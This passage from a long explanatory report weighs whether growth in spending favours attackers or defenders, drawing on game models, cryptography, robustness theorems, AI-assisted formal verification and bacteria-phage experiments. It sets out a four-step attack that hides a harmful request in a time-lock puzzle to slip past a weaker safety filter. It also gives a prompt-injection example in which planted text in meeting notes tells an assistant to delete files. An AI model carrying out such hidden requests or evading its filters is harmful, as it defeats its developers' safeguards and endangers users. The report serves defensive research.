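In Bono's model, growth in spending can help the defender first and the attacker later, the opposite of its effect in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Bono's model has no finite list of holes to close, and the more the defender has deployed, the more the attacker gains by undermining it. Suppose q₀ is 20%, h is 1 + ln(1 + a) and δs is 4 ÷ (1 + a), where a is the attacker's investment. These functions are invented but meet Bono's conditions. If both sides invest equally, the chance of a breach falls from 20% to 12% at one unit each, then rises to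 15% at ten units and 22% at a hundred.

The two sides might never spend that much, since each stops when another unit of spending costs more than it returns. Bono proves that, under certain conditions, the race settles at the same point wherever it starts. Still, the example makes OD-scaling look less like a general law. OD-scaling depends on the defender being able to use up the attacker's opportunities faster than the attacker can wear down the defenses.

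### The attacker's goal and the defender's choices

Some critics reject the idea that a technology has an offense-defense balance. An essay from The Course Correct argues that the balance is a property of a particular conflict, including its opponents and their aims. In its example, an invader must spend three times as much as the defender to seize half of a mountainous country, but only as much as the defender to seize all of it, because the defender's small population has to spread out. Border walls might protect a country from one neighbor but make it safer for another neighbor to attack with a pathogen, since the pathogen would be less likely to spread back across the border.

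This is a good objection to sweeping claims such as "AI favors defense". It is a weaker objection to the models, because Garfinkel and Dafoe also define a balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. In their flaw model, the objective can matter a great deal. Suppose a program has ten flaws and the defender finds seven, leaving three. An attacker who needs four flaws, the number of Windows zero-days used in the Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, cannot succeed, while an attacker who needs only one can expect to find it with about 3.3 units of effort.

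Strategy can also change the contest. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish quantitative change, such as building more battleships of an existing type, from qualitative change, such as inventing a new type. They consider quantitative change easier to predict. Their models can estimate what happens when both sides search harder for known kinds of flaw, but not what happens when someone invents a new kind of attack.

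### Can a developer cover every prompt?

Nobody designed these models for jailbreaks, so applying them to prompts is an inference. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to check. But a developer doesn't have to check them all if training against one attack also protects the model against similar ones. Each route to cover would then be a method, such as role-play or writing a request in code, rather than a single prompt. The known methods may be few enough for a developer to cover, but people keep inventing more.

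Local defense superiority is also doubtful. A good patch removes a software flaw, whereas training a model against a method of attack may only make the method work less often. If the attack still works once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker who can make 100,000 attempts should expect about ten successes. Jailbreaking therefore resembles the missile model more than the flaw model. The developer can still make jailbreaks much harder, but it has to keep reducing the failure rate as attackers make more attempts.

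Saturation seems more feasible if the developer limits what the system can do. An email assistant that has no means of sending messages can't send one for an attacker, however the prompt is worded. But the user loses a useful feature, and the limit doesn't prevent false information in the assistant's replies. For a general-purpose chatbot, the models suggest that increased spending on both sides could keep helping attackers for a long time. How long depends largely on how many untried attacks each round of training also blocks.

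## Mathematical limits on robust machine learning, and defenses that come with proofs

In cryptography, growth on both sides usually favors the defender. Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a string of bits that an eavesdropper doesn't know. If the eavesdropper has no better method than trying every possible key (brute force), each extra bit doubles the work. The table assumes a trillion guesses a second.

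| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1 second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 hours |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10¹⁹ years |

A longer key adds very little work for its user. AES, a standard cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The user does about 40% more work, and the attacker's search becomes 2¹²⁸ times as long. If both sides' computing power doubles every year, adding one bit to the key each year cancels the attacker's gain and leaves the user nearly all of their increased computing power for other uses.

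The defender's advantage is smaller for RSA, a system in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. An attacker can find the private key by factoring a large number into two primes, and the best published method, the Number Field Sieve, is far faster than brute force. Even so, by common estimates, lengthening a key from 2,048 to 3,072 bits makes decryption take three or four times as long and factoring about 65,000 times as long.

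So far, AI is publicly known to have weakened only short RSA keys. In September 2026 Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt factoring software to graphics chips (GPUs), then factored an 896-bit number in ten days using about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026). *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the agents found two ways to make attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

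Nobody has proved that factoring can't be done much faster. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, a famous open problem. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a way to factor in polynomial time, where the work grows only as a fixed power of the key's length. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traced part of the rumor to six Google papers. According to one expert, the paper on factoring proves how long the Number Field Sieve takes but doesn't speed it up. At the end of the month there was still no public evidence that anyone had broken 2,048-bit RSA, as Lazzaroni noted in *Une IA aurait réussi à casser le chiffrement RSA* (2026).

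If someone did find a method whose work grows as the cube of the key's length, doubling the length would increase both the attacker's work and the user's work about eightfold. Longer keys would then no longer favor the defender. Users could switch to another cipher, but that wouldn't protect encrypted files that an attacker had already copied.

### What a learned system would need

A learned system would have the same advantage if each small addition to its defenses multiplied the amount of searching an attacker had to do. Layers of defense could do this in principle. If four filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, one attack in 10,000 gets past all four, and a fifth filter makes it one in 100,000. But if all the filters miss the same attacks, 10% still get through no matter how many filters the developer adds.

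Encryption also doesn't reveal whether an attacker's guess is close. A key with 127 of 128 bits right produces gibberish, just as a random key does, whereas a classifier's confidence score or a chatbot's hesitant refusal can show whether the attacker's last change helped. And only one key decrypts a message, while a chatbot has to accept nearly everything people type.

### What robustness costs in data, parameters and computing time

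Several theorems suggest that robustness is hard to achieve in a learned system. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied simple models of data in which each example belongs to one of two classes. In one model, each example has d features, all noisy and only weakly correlated with the class. A single labeled example can be enough to learn to classify new ones well. But if an attacker can shift every feature by a small fixed amount, the learner needs roughly √d examples. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, that is about 100 times as many for 10,000 features and 1,000 times as many for a million.

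Robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning because most of what a learner takes from one example is noise. On ordinary data, the resulting errors point in random directions and mostly cancel out. An attacker can push each feature in whichever direction makes the error worse, so the errors add up. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, and no training method can avoid the need for them, because a smaller sample doesn't contain enough information. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments on standard image datasets.

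The extra examples may not all need labels, though. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the risk of error under attack into two parts: whether a model's answer is right, and whether it stays the same when someone alters the input. Only the first part depends on labels. They proved that with enough unlabeled data, robust learning in the setting that Schmidt and colleagues studied can be almost as easy as ordinary learning, and they used this approach to improve robustness on two small image datasets. But more training data can also widen the gap between robust and standard models in performance on new data, according to a proof by Chen and colleagues cited in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020).

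These results mean that the defender needs more resources at the start, but they don't imply that the attacker's advantage grows with effort. In the two-class model, a learner with enough examples resists every permitted change, so an attacker gains nothing by searching longer.

A robust model may also have to be very large. A smooth model is one whose output changes only a little when its input does. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a limit on how smooth a model can be if it fits noisy training data closely. Let L be the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input, n the number of training examples, d the number of dimensions in each example and p the number of adjustable parameters in the model. Then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

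L ≥ √(n × d ÷ p).

The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are coin flips, 0 or 1. In many high-dimensional distributions, including the bell curve, a smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all inputs. This property, isoperimetry, implies that a model can't output 0 on a large share of inputs and 1 on another large share unless it is steep. If its steepness is at most L, one of the two regions must have a probability below about e^(−d ÷ L²), where d is the number of input dimensions.

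For a given model to fit, all the training examples with the label that belongs to that rare region, about half the total, would have to fall inside it. The chance of this is at most about e^(−n × d ÷ 2L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p meaningfully different models, so for at least one of them to be likely to fit, p has to be at least about n × d ÷ L². Rearranging this gives the formula.

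For a dataset of 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, about 60,000 parameters can be enough to fit the labels, but the formula then puts L at 28 or more. Reducing L to 1 would take about 47 million parameters. In general, making the model smoother by reducing L tenfold requires a hundredfold increase in p, the number of parameters.

The exact figures shouldn't be taken literally, because pixels in real images are closely related, which makes the effective number of dimensions much smaller than 784. The theorem also assumes that the labels contain noise, that the model fits some of that noise, and that small changes to the model's parameters have limited effects. The bound doesn't apply to a model that ignores the noise. The formula gives only the minimum number of parameters, so a model that has enough could still be fragile.

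Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) dropped the assumption about how the data are distributed and obtained a weaker bound, √(n ÷ p), without the factor for dimensions. Two papers from 2026 continue this line. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* concerns simple networks whose parameters can be any size, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* concerns a family of distributions that includes the bell curve.

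Even with enough data and parameters, finding the robust model may take too long. Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn (2019), in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time can find one from relatively few examples. They also constructed a task that a simple method learns easily when robustness isn't required, but that no efficient method that learns from averages over the data can learn robustly. Much of standard machine learning works this way.

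This can happen, for example, when an input contains its label twice. One copy is unencrypted and easy to tamper with, while the other is encrypted and spread over the whole input, so small changes can't destroy it. Someone with the key can classify robustly, but a learner without it has to rely on the fragile copy. More computing helps that learner about as much as it helps someone trying to break the encryption.

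Ordinary photographs don't contain secret codes, and nobody has shown that recognizing them robustly is hard in this way. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan replied with a more hopeful result in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019). They proved that whenever an efficient robust classifier exists, either the defender can feasibly learn it or the task gives cryptographers a hard problem they can use to build new cryptography.

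### Filters that are weaker than the model they guard

Developers often put a small filter that uses little compute in front of a large model to catch harmful prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no such filter can work if time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a sealed message that takes a set amount of computing to open. In a standard design, opening it requires squaring a number many times in sequence, while the sender has a shortcut for sealing it.

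The attack works as follows.

1. The attacker seals a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to open but the filter doesn't.
2. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the attacker writes an innocent-looking prompt with another language model and uses the puzzle's random-looking bits to make those choices.
3. The filter can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one without as much computing as the puzzle demands, so it lets the prompt through.
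4. The model recovers the bits, opens the puzzle and carries out the request.

In this case the cryptography protects the attacker. Doubling the computing budgets of both the filter and the model doesn't help, because the attacker can make the puzzle twice as long. A filter as powerful as the model would close the gap between them, but Ball and colleagues point out that the developer would then have to make sure the filter was safe, and might as well use it in place of the model.

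The proof shows that such a model can exist, but Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in contrived ways. Commercial chatbots aren't built to extract hidden puzzles from ordinary sentences. The researchers reply that other security flaws have also seemed contrived, including one that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency system Ethereum. A less contrived version of the problem arises whenever a model can read a code or a language that its filter can't.

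A related theorem covers filters that check the model's answers, including filters with more computing time than the model has. It applies only where harm is hard to recognize, as with a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. A filter can catch an answer that anyone could recognize as a bomb recipe. The theorems don't rule out defenses that look inside the model, since they concern filters that see only its inputs and outputs.

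### Certificates for small changes

Some defenses come with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed, so the defender doesn't have to keep up with new attacks of that kind. Randomized smoothing is one such defense for image classifiers. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has a classifier label them all and takes the most common label. A small change to the original image shifts all the noisy copies by the same small amount. The distributions of noisy copies before and after the change mostly overlap, so a label that had a large majority remains the most common.

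Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how far the image can move. If a share q of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, that label can't change within a distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(q),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ at 0.5 and 84% of the copies agreeing, R is about 0.5. With 99% agreeing, it is about 1.2. The defender has to estimate q from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1%.

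On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they could certify correct labels for 49% of the test images at a distance of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. These distances are very small. If each color value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a distance of 0.5 could change a single value by half its range, or change all of the roughly 150,000 values in an image equally, by about a third of one brightness level out of 255.

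The number of noisy copies needed grows rapidly with the certified distance. Even if every copy gets the same label, 100,000 copies can certify a distance of only about 3.8σ. Reaching 5σ takes about 24 million copies, and 6σ takes about 7 billion. A larger σ extends the distance without more copies but makes images harder to recognize. The best accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 67% to 44% as σ rose from 0.25 to 1. At a given σ, each increase in distance multiplies the defender's own work, unlike in encryption, where a little extra work by the defender multiplies the attacker's.

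Within the certified distance, extra computing doesn't help the attacker. But an attacker can exceed that distance by rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object. Certifying a distance also transfers poorly to jailbreaks, because two prompts with the same meaning may share almost no words.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A developer can also accept that a model will make mistakes and limit the harm they can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a design for AI assistants that divides the work between two models so that untrusted text never reaches the one that decides what to do. The design doesn't rely on a language model to recognize a prompt injection.

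Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the details are in the meeting notes. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to find the notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. A second model, which can't use any tools, extracts the details from the notes. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, it has no effect, because the program has no step for deleting files.

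The hidden text could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore runs the program in a special interpreter that labels every value with its source and who may see it. Before each action, the interpreter checks those labels against a security policy. If the policy doesn't allow sending the document to an address taken from the notes, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that permits or forbids email as a whole. If the sandbox allows email, an injected prompt can still leak data in a plausible message.

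On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI assistants, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The design works poorly for open-ended requests such as "do whatever this email asks", where the plan has to come from untrusted text. Frequent requests for approval could also teach users to click "yes" without reading.

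Even with CaMeL, an injected message can make the assistant's summary of an email false. Some information can also leak indirectly. If a program fails only when a private message contains a certain word, the failure reveals that the word is there. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticizes the choice of a restricted form of Python for CaMeL's programs, because several features of the language make it hard to analyze where information flows. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

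### Proving that software can't fail in a given way

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property and having a small, trusted program check each step of the proof. It used to be too expensive for most software; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI can now write the proofs, and nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker rejects any invalid step, as Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025).

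Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude on 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. For 239 of these tests, Claude strengthened the claim from "none of these inputs caused a crash" to "no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash" and proved it, though it sometimes had to fix bugs first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reported that the work took a few weeks.

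There are more than 2^(500,000,000) possible inputs of that size, far too many to test, but a proof covers all of them. The defender has reached saturation for the property proved, and an attacker with a thousand times more computing power still won't find a crash. Training a chatbot against known jailbreaks gives the developer no such guarantee about untried ones.

Attackers can still look for flaws that the proofs don't cover. The Anthropic proofs concern crashes and memory errors, so a library could pass and still return wrong answers. They also assume that the program does one thing at a time and runs on a RISC-V processor, but most people run these libraries on other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers. Its assumptions include a specific processor model and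 no interference from outside the program.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attack on a file-compression program written by ten AI agents. The agents had proved in the language Lean that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. The blogger had Claude attack the program without telling it about the proofs. After about 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs outside it. One was in the part of the program that opens archive files, which the agents had never verified.

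The other was in the software that runs every Lean program. To store n bytes, it reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. A 156-byte file could set n to 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest value n could take. The sum then wrapped around to 23, like an odometer passing its maximum. The program reserved only 23 bytes and could then write far more data than they could hold.

Such gaps are a problem, but they are much smaller than the software as a whole. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of code from the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. That is a lot to review but only 0.4% of the total. As it should, the method failed to verify older versions of Signal with known flaws, and it identified those flaws, according to Schneier's *Formal Verification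 of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). The proofs cover a small program for one-to-one messaging rather than Signal's whole code library, as EconoTimes noted in *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

More computing power can make proofs easier to produce, but people still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think the bottleneck has already moved to specifying the right properties and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns that "formally verified software" is a misleading label, because people only verify particular properties of it. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of such software by a thousand, which leaves much less expert attention for checking whether each claim means anything. He also expects proofs to work better for a database than for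 a user interface, since nobody can define a good interface mathematically.

The same difficulty limits proofs about chatbots. A developer can prove that an assistant's software never sends a file to an unapproved address, because "file" and "approved" can be defined exactly. But "harmful advice" has no exact definition, and the same chemistry answer may help a student or a poisoner.

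## Bacteria and phages evolving against each other in the laboratory

A proof can settle a contest between an attacker and a defender only if someone can define exactly what the attacker must not achieve. Otherwise, the surest way to find out which side gains is to record what happens as both adapt. Biologists have done this with bacteria and phages for decades.

Researchers mix bacteria and phages in a flask of broth, leave them for a day, then move a little of the mixture into fresh broth and repeat. In *Trade-offs between receptor modification and fitness drive host-bacteriophage co-evolution* (2024), Chen, Zhao and colleagues moved about a hundredth of each culture every day for 30 days. Bacteria have to double between six and seven times a day to make up for that dilution, or about 200 generations over the whole experiment. Some laboratories instead use a chemostat, a vessel in which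 fresh broth flows in and the mixture flows out at the same steady rate.

In a time-shift test, researchers put a drop of thawed phages from one date on a layer of bacteria from another, and a clear spot appears if the phages can kill the bacteria. Control flasks help show which changes are responses to the enemy. *Predictable Molecular Adaptation of Coevolving Enterococcus faecium and Lytic Phage EfV12-phi1* (Wandro, Oliver and colleagues, 2019) reports that a phage changed in four genes, but three of those changes also appeared in phages grown on bacteria that had never been exposed to phages.

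### Races that stopped early

Most early experiments used *Escherichia coli* B, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium. In a full cycle of the arms race, the bacteria become resistant and the phages then become able to infect them again. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) reports that the races in these experiments lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles. In the shortest, the bacteria became resistant and the phages never overcame this resistance. In the longest, the phages overcame it once, but the bacteria then became resistant again and stayed that way. Experiments with cholera bacteria and several marine bacteria gave similar results.

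Perry, Barrick and Bohannan (2015), in *The Molecular and Genetic Basis of Repeatable Coevolution*, looked for the mutations behind one such race. They grew *E. coli* B with the phage T3 in seven chemostats for 30 days. In all seven, resistant bacteria appeared, then a mutant phage that could infect them, then bacteria that resisted both phages.

| | Original bacteria | First resistant bacteria | Second resistant bacteria |
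|---|---|---|---|
| Original phage | Infects | Fails | Fails |
| Mutant phage | Infects | Infects | Fails |

T3 attaches to sugar chains on the surface of the bacterium. In every chemostat, the first resistant bacteria had a mutation in *waaG*, a gene the cell needs to build the outer part of those chains. Some mutations deleted a small piece of the gene, some garbled everything after a certain point, one cut the gene short, and others changed a single amino acid in the protein it makes. Far fewer mutations worked for the phages. All seven mutant phages had changed the same amino acid, out of more than 550, in the protein that attaches to the sugars, and only two replacements appeared there. The phage gene is about 50% longer than *waaG*, so the difference is not simply due to a smaller gene.

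Perry and colleagues isolated and sequenced two of the bacteria that resisted both phages. One had lost several genes for its surface sugars. The other had a broken gene for a protein that the bacterium can do without but that T3 needs to copy its DNA, which probably explains the bacterium's resistance.

These results fit the asymmetry that Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin proposed in 1985. Many mutations change or remove a bacterium's receptor, the surface structure that a phage attaches to, but very few phage mutations let the phage attach to the changed receptor or to a new one. This asymmetry depends on the kind of defense. With CRISPR immunity, the bacterium has to match a piece of the phage's DNA, so the phage has the easier task.

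*The Zoetrope effect in phage evolution* (Rodriguez-Valera and Martin-Cuadrado, 2026) reports an estimated wait of more than seven years for T4, another phage of *E. coli*, to produce a mutant that could infect resistant bacteria. If such mutants appear at random, a 30-day experiment has at most about a 1% chance of producing one. A race that seems to have stopped may therefore just be very slow. Ten times as many phages would cut a seven-year wait to about eight months.

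The outcome also depends on which defenses the bacteria evolve. Chen and colleagues grew three strains of *Salmonella* with the same phage, using three cultures per strain. The phages died out with one strain and survived with the other two. Some mutations removed the receptor that the phage attaches to, and no phage overcame them. Others only made it harder for phages to attach. Several of these weaker mutations together could give complete resistance to the original phage, but evolved phages could still infect the bacteria. The strain that eliminated its phages had a higher mutation rate, and resistance slowed its growth less.

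### Races that kept going

In 2002 Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey described a much longer race, between the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage called phi-2. They and later researchers repeatedly moved the pair to fresh, rich broth, in some experiments for about 450 bacterial generations, and ran time-shift tests on both the bacteria and the phages.

Koskella and Brockhurst divide this race into two phases. For the first 200 to 250 generations, the two sides were in an arms race. A resistance mutation would spread through the bacteria, then a phage mutation would restore infection, and the cycle would repeat, making both sides broader generalists. The escalation then slowed and stopped, mainly because being a generalist had become too much of a disadvantage. The resistance mutations altered surface molecules that the bacteria also use for other purposes, and the phages that could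 infect the widest range of bacteria seemed to reproduce more slowly. Fluctuating selection then replaced the arms race.

Lenski and Levin's asymmetry also appeared in this race. A single mutation can make *P. fluorescens* resistant to many phages, while phi-2 seems to need several successive mutations to infect many bacteria. The phage still kept up, and Koskella and Brockhurst suggest that large populations and short generations can make up for having few ways to adapt.

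They also suggest why the early races were so short. *E. coli* B had lived in laboratories for a long time and had defects in its surface sugars, and its phages had become specialists through many rounds of growth on that one host. The longer races mostly involved bacteria taken from the wild more recently, including an *E. coli* strain from an outbreak of diarrhea. If this is right, the early experiments mainly show how an overspecialized attacker fares when its target changes.

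Phages can overcome bacterial resistance even in a short experiment. Wandro and colleagues grew a bacterium from human stool with a phage from sewage for eight days. The bacteria became resistant, but most of the evolved phages that the researchers tested could infect most of the evolved bacteria. The phages had gained extra copies of part of the gene for the fibers they use to attach to bacteria.

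Shaking a flask of bacteria and phages raises the pressure on both sides because they meet more often. Resistance becomes more useful to the bacteria, and a way around it becomes more useful to the phages. Shaking sped up the arms race between *P. fluorescens* and the phage phi-2. Faster escalation doesn't by itself favor either side, but it may mean that the disadvantages of being a generalist end it sooner.

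### How phage lambda got out of a dead end

Lambda, another phage of *E. coli*, attaches to LamB, a protein that the bacterium uses to take in the sugar maltose. The bacteria usually first become resistant through a mutation in *malT*, a gene that controls how much LamB they make. According to *More evolvable bacteriophages better suppress their host* (2024), this mutation usually comes first because a repetitive stretch in *malT* makes copying errors common and because making less LamB saves the bacterium a little energy. The mutants are almost completely resistant.

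Meyer (2012), in *Coevolution of Bacterial-Phage Interactions*, found that the phage lambda could restart the arms race by switching to a second bacterial receptor, the protein OmpF. Lambda did this in 24 of 96 populations. The switch took four mutations in the gene for the protein lambda uses to attach to bacteria. Meyer put the chance of all four arising at once at about one in a thousand trillion trillion, according to The New York Times (2012), yet lambda repeatedly acquired them within weeks.

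Lambda could do so because the first mutations were useful before the switch. *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* (2022) describes the order of events.

1. Lambda is at first poor at infecting *E. coli*, and some mutations make it better at using LamB.
2. The improved phages put more pressure on the bacteria, and resistance spreads.
3. With resistant bacteria all around, further mutations toward using OmpF become worthwhile, but only for phages that already have some of the earlier ones.

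The defense thus helped select for phages that could get around it, and it also let the phage population survive long enough to evolve a way to do so. Meyer found that lambda could persist among bacteria with the *malT* mutation but not among bacteria with no working LamB.

Some bacteria had a second layer of defense that could block lambda's switch to a new receptor. Mutations in the genes *manY* and *manZ* made it harder for the phage to get its DNA into the cell, so being able to use a new receptor helped it much less. Where lambda did make the switch, a new arms race began and both sides diversified rapidly.

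Gupta, Peng and colleagues reported in 2022 that, in the race between phage lambda and *E. coli*, some of the types that took over descended from lineages that had stayed rare for generations, rather than from the previous leaders. They called this leapfrog dynamics. The pattern appeared in the DNA but not in cross-tests between phages and bacteria from different dates, which fitted a steady arms race in which each new type outdid the last. A defender who studies only the most successful current attacks could be unprepared for one that develops from an attack that had seemed unsuccessful.

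### Why beaten phages survive

Phages often persist even if they never overcome the bacteria's resistance. Chaudhry, Pleška and colleagues, in *Leaky resistance and the conditions for the existence of lytic bacteriophage* (2018), grew *E. coli* with a form of lambda that always kills the cells it infects, in 10 cultures with rich broth and 12 with maltose as the main food. Resistant bacteria took over all 22, and the researchers found no phages that had adapted to infect them. But the phages survived in all 10 broth cultures, at about one phage for every ten bacteria, and in 7 of the 12 maltose cultures.

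The phages had to multiply a hundredfold each day to make up for the dilution. Chaudhry and colleagues concluded that the phages did so by infecting resistant bacteria that had become susceptible again, which the researchers call leaky resistance. In their model, the phages survive if at least about one resistant cell in 100,000 becomes susceptible every hour. With a billion bacteria in each milliliter, that would supply 10,000 newly susceptible cells per milliliter per hour. The threshold is approximate, but the researchers did find resistant colonies with susceptible descendants. The biologist Max Delbrück had suggested the same mechanism more than 70 years earlier without working out whether the numbers were plausible.

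A defense with rare lapses can therefore let an attacker survive indefinitely, and a surviving attacker may eventually find a better method, as phage lambda did. Unpatched computers may similarly keep old malicious software in circulation.

### Whether losing slows an attacker down

The Molecular Ecologist's *Genomic data reveal links between demography and adaptation in experimental host-virus coevolution* notes that parasites that are losing to their hosts can also lose their usual advantage in numbers, and therefore much of their supply of mutants. Daily transfers can obscure this effect because the researchers change the population sizes each time.

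In *The feedback between selection and demography shapes genomic diversity during coevolution*, Retel, Kowallik and colleagues (2019) grew a single-celled alga, *Chlorella variabilis*, in three chemostats, which let population sizes rise and fall. The experiment ran for 100 days, or about 100 generations, and they added a virus on day 12. Both populations varied in size about a hundredfold. In an earlier experiment, described in *Population size changes and selection drive patterns of parallel evolution* (2018), algae grown without the virus kept a steady population size.

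After a resistance mutation spread, the algae multiplied and accumulated new mutations. When the virus first adapted to the resistant algae, its numbers rose and the algae declined. The algae extended their resistance three times, and the virus caught up twice. By day 57 or 75, some algae could resist viruses from every date in the experiment.

The researchers counted an average of 388 new genetic variants in the algae, which won, and 9 in the virus. But the algal genome is about 140 times as long, so the virus had more variants relative to the length of its genome. More than half of the algal variants probably had little or no effect, while nearly all of those in the virus changed a protein.

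Later work casts doubt on the idea that the virus lost because it ran short of mutations. In *Strong selection and high mutation supply characterize experimental Chlorovirus evolution*, Retel, Kowallik and colleagues (2022) compared these chemostats with three others in which a faster flow had reduced the swings. They found no clear difference in how quickly the virus evolved to infect more algae, although six chemostats are too few to rule out a moderate one. The virus population never fell below about three billion. Roughly 1,500 viruses per generation would acquire any particular mutation at the population's typical size, and about 60 would at its smallest.

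By the same arithmetic, a virus with two particular new mutations at once would appear only about once in 33,000 generations, and the race lasted about 75. A fall in numbers may therefore matter little to an attacker that needs one more change, but a great deal to one that needs two together. The experiments don't establish whether the rarity of double mutations stopped the virus.

Nobody seems to have measured how strong this feedback is among human attackers. It probably depends on who pays for their work. A criminal group that lives on ransoms has less to spend on new methods when the old ones fail, and its members may move on to easier targets. A state agency's budget doesn't depend on its recent successes. The feedback on the defender may also be reversed. Resistant algae multiply and produce more variants, whereas a company that hasn't had a break-in for years may cut its security budget.

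AI attackers can face a similar problem, but they run short of information. If an attacking model learns only from attempts that earn a reward, it learns almost nothing from a defender it never beats. Its developers can reward partial successes or start it on a weaker defender, much as biologists can train phages on easier hosts. Either method can help the attacker recover before it has beaten its real opponent.

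### What flasks leave out

Most of these experiments involve one kind of bacterium and one kind of phage in a simple, well-mixed environment. With other species present, coevolution sometimes slows down and sometimes continues as before. A defense can also seem less harmful to the bacterium in rich broth than it would be elsewhere. For example, an *E. coli* cell that stops making LamB takes in maltose less well, but this matters little if there is plenty of other food.

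*Bacteria-Phage Antagonistic Coevolution in Soil* (Gómez and Buckling, 2011) found fluctuating selection instead of escalation between bacteria and phages in a soil community. The bacteria were more resistant to phages from their own time than to phages from the past or future. The researchers think high resistance was too much of a handicap in soil. The Scientist's *Evolution outside the lab* noted that even this experiment was simpler than nature, where bacteria and phages also face predators, other phages and more species of bacteria.

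Rodriguez-Valera and Martin-Cuadrado go further and argue that laboratory conditions exaggerate arms races, and that many successful phages in nature hardly change. One of their examples is a phage from 1,300-year-old human feces whose DNA is 97.7% identical to that of phages in people's guts today. But overall similarity is weak evidence against an arms race, because in Perry and colleagues' experiment a phage could overcome resistance by changing just one of the roughly 38,000 letters in its DNA. A stronger example is a group of phages that had the same attachment gene in Svalbard and Greenland, because an arms race would be most likely to leave differences in that gene.

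Experiments with phages also can't show what foresight would change. Lambda evolved to use a second receptor because its first mutations happened to help it use the original one. If those mutations had been useless on their own, lambda would probably never have reached the second receptor, but a person who understood both receptors could have made all four changes together. Similarly, the seven-year wait for T4 is an estimate of how hard the problem is for random mutation, and an engineer might solve it much sooner. Defenders can also plan, since a developer can look for the equivalent of removing the receptor before anyone attacks, whereas bacteria have to wait for the right mutation.

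## Experiments that give one side more variation, resources or training

Biologists can also change the conditions of these races and compare the results with a race they left alone. They might give both sides more food, move microbes between tubes, raise the bacteria's mutation rate, train the phages beforehand or expose the bacteria to two threats at once.

### More food and more migration

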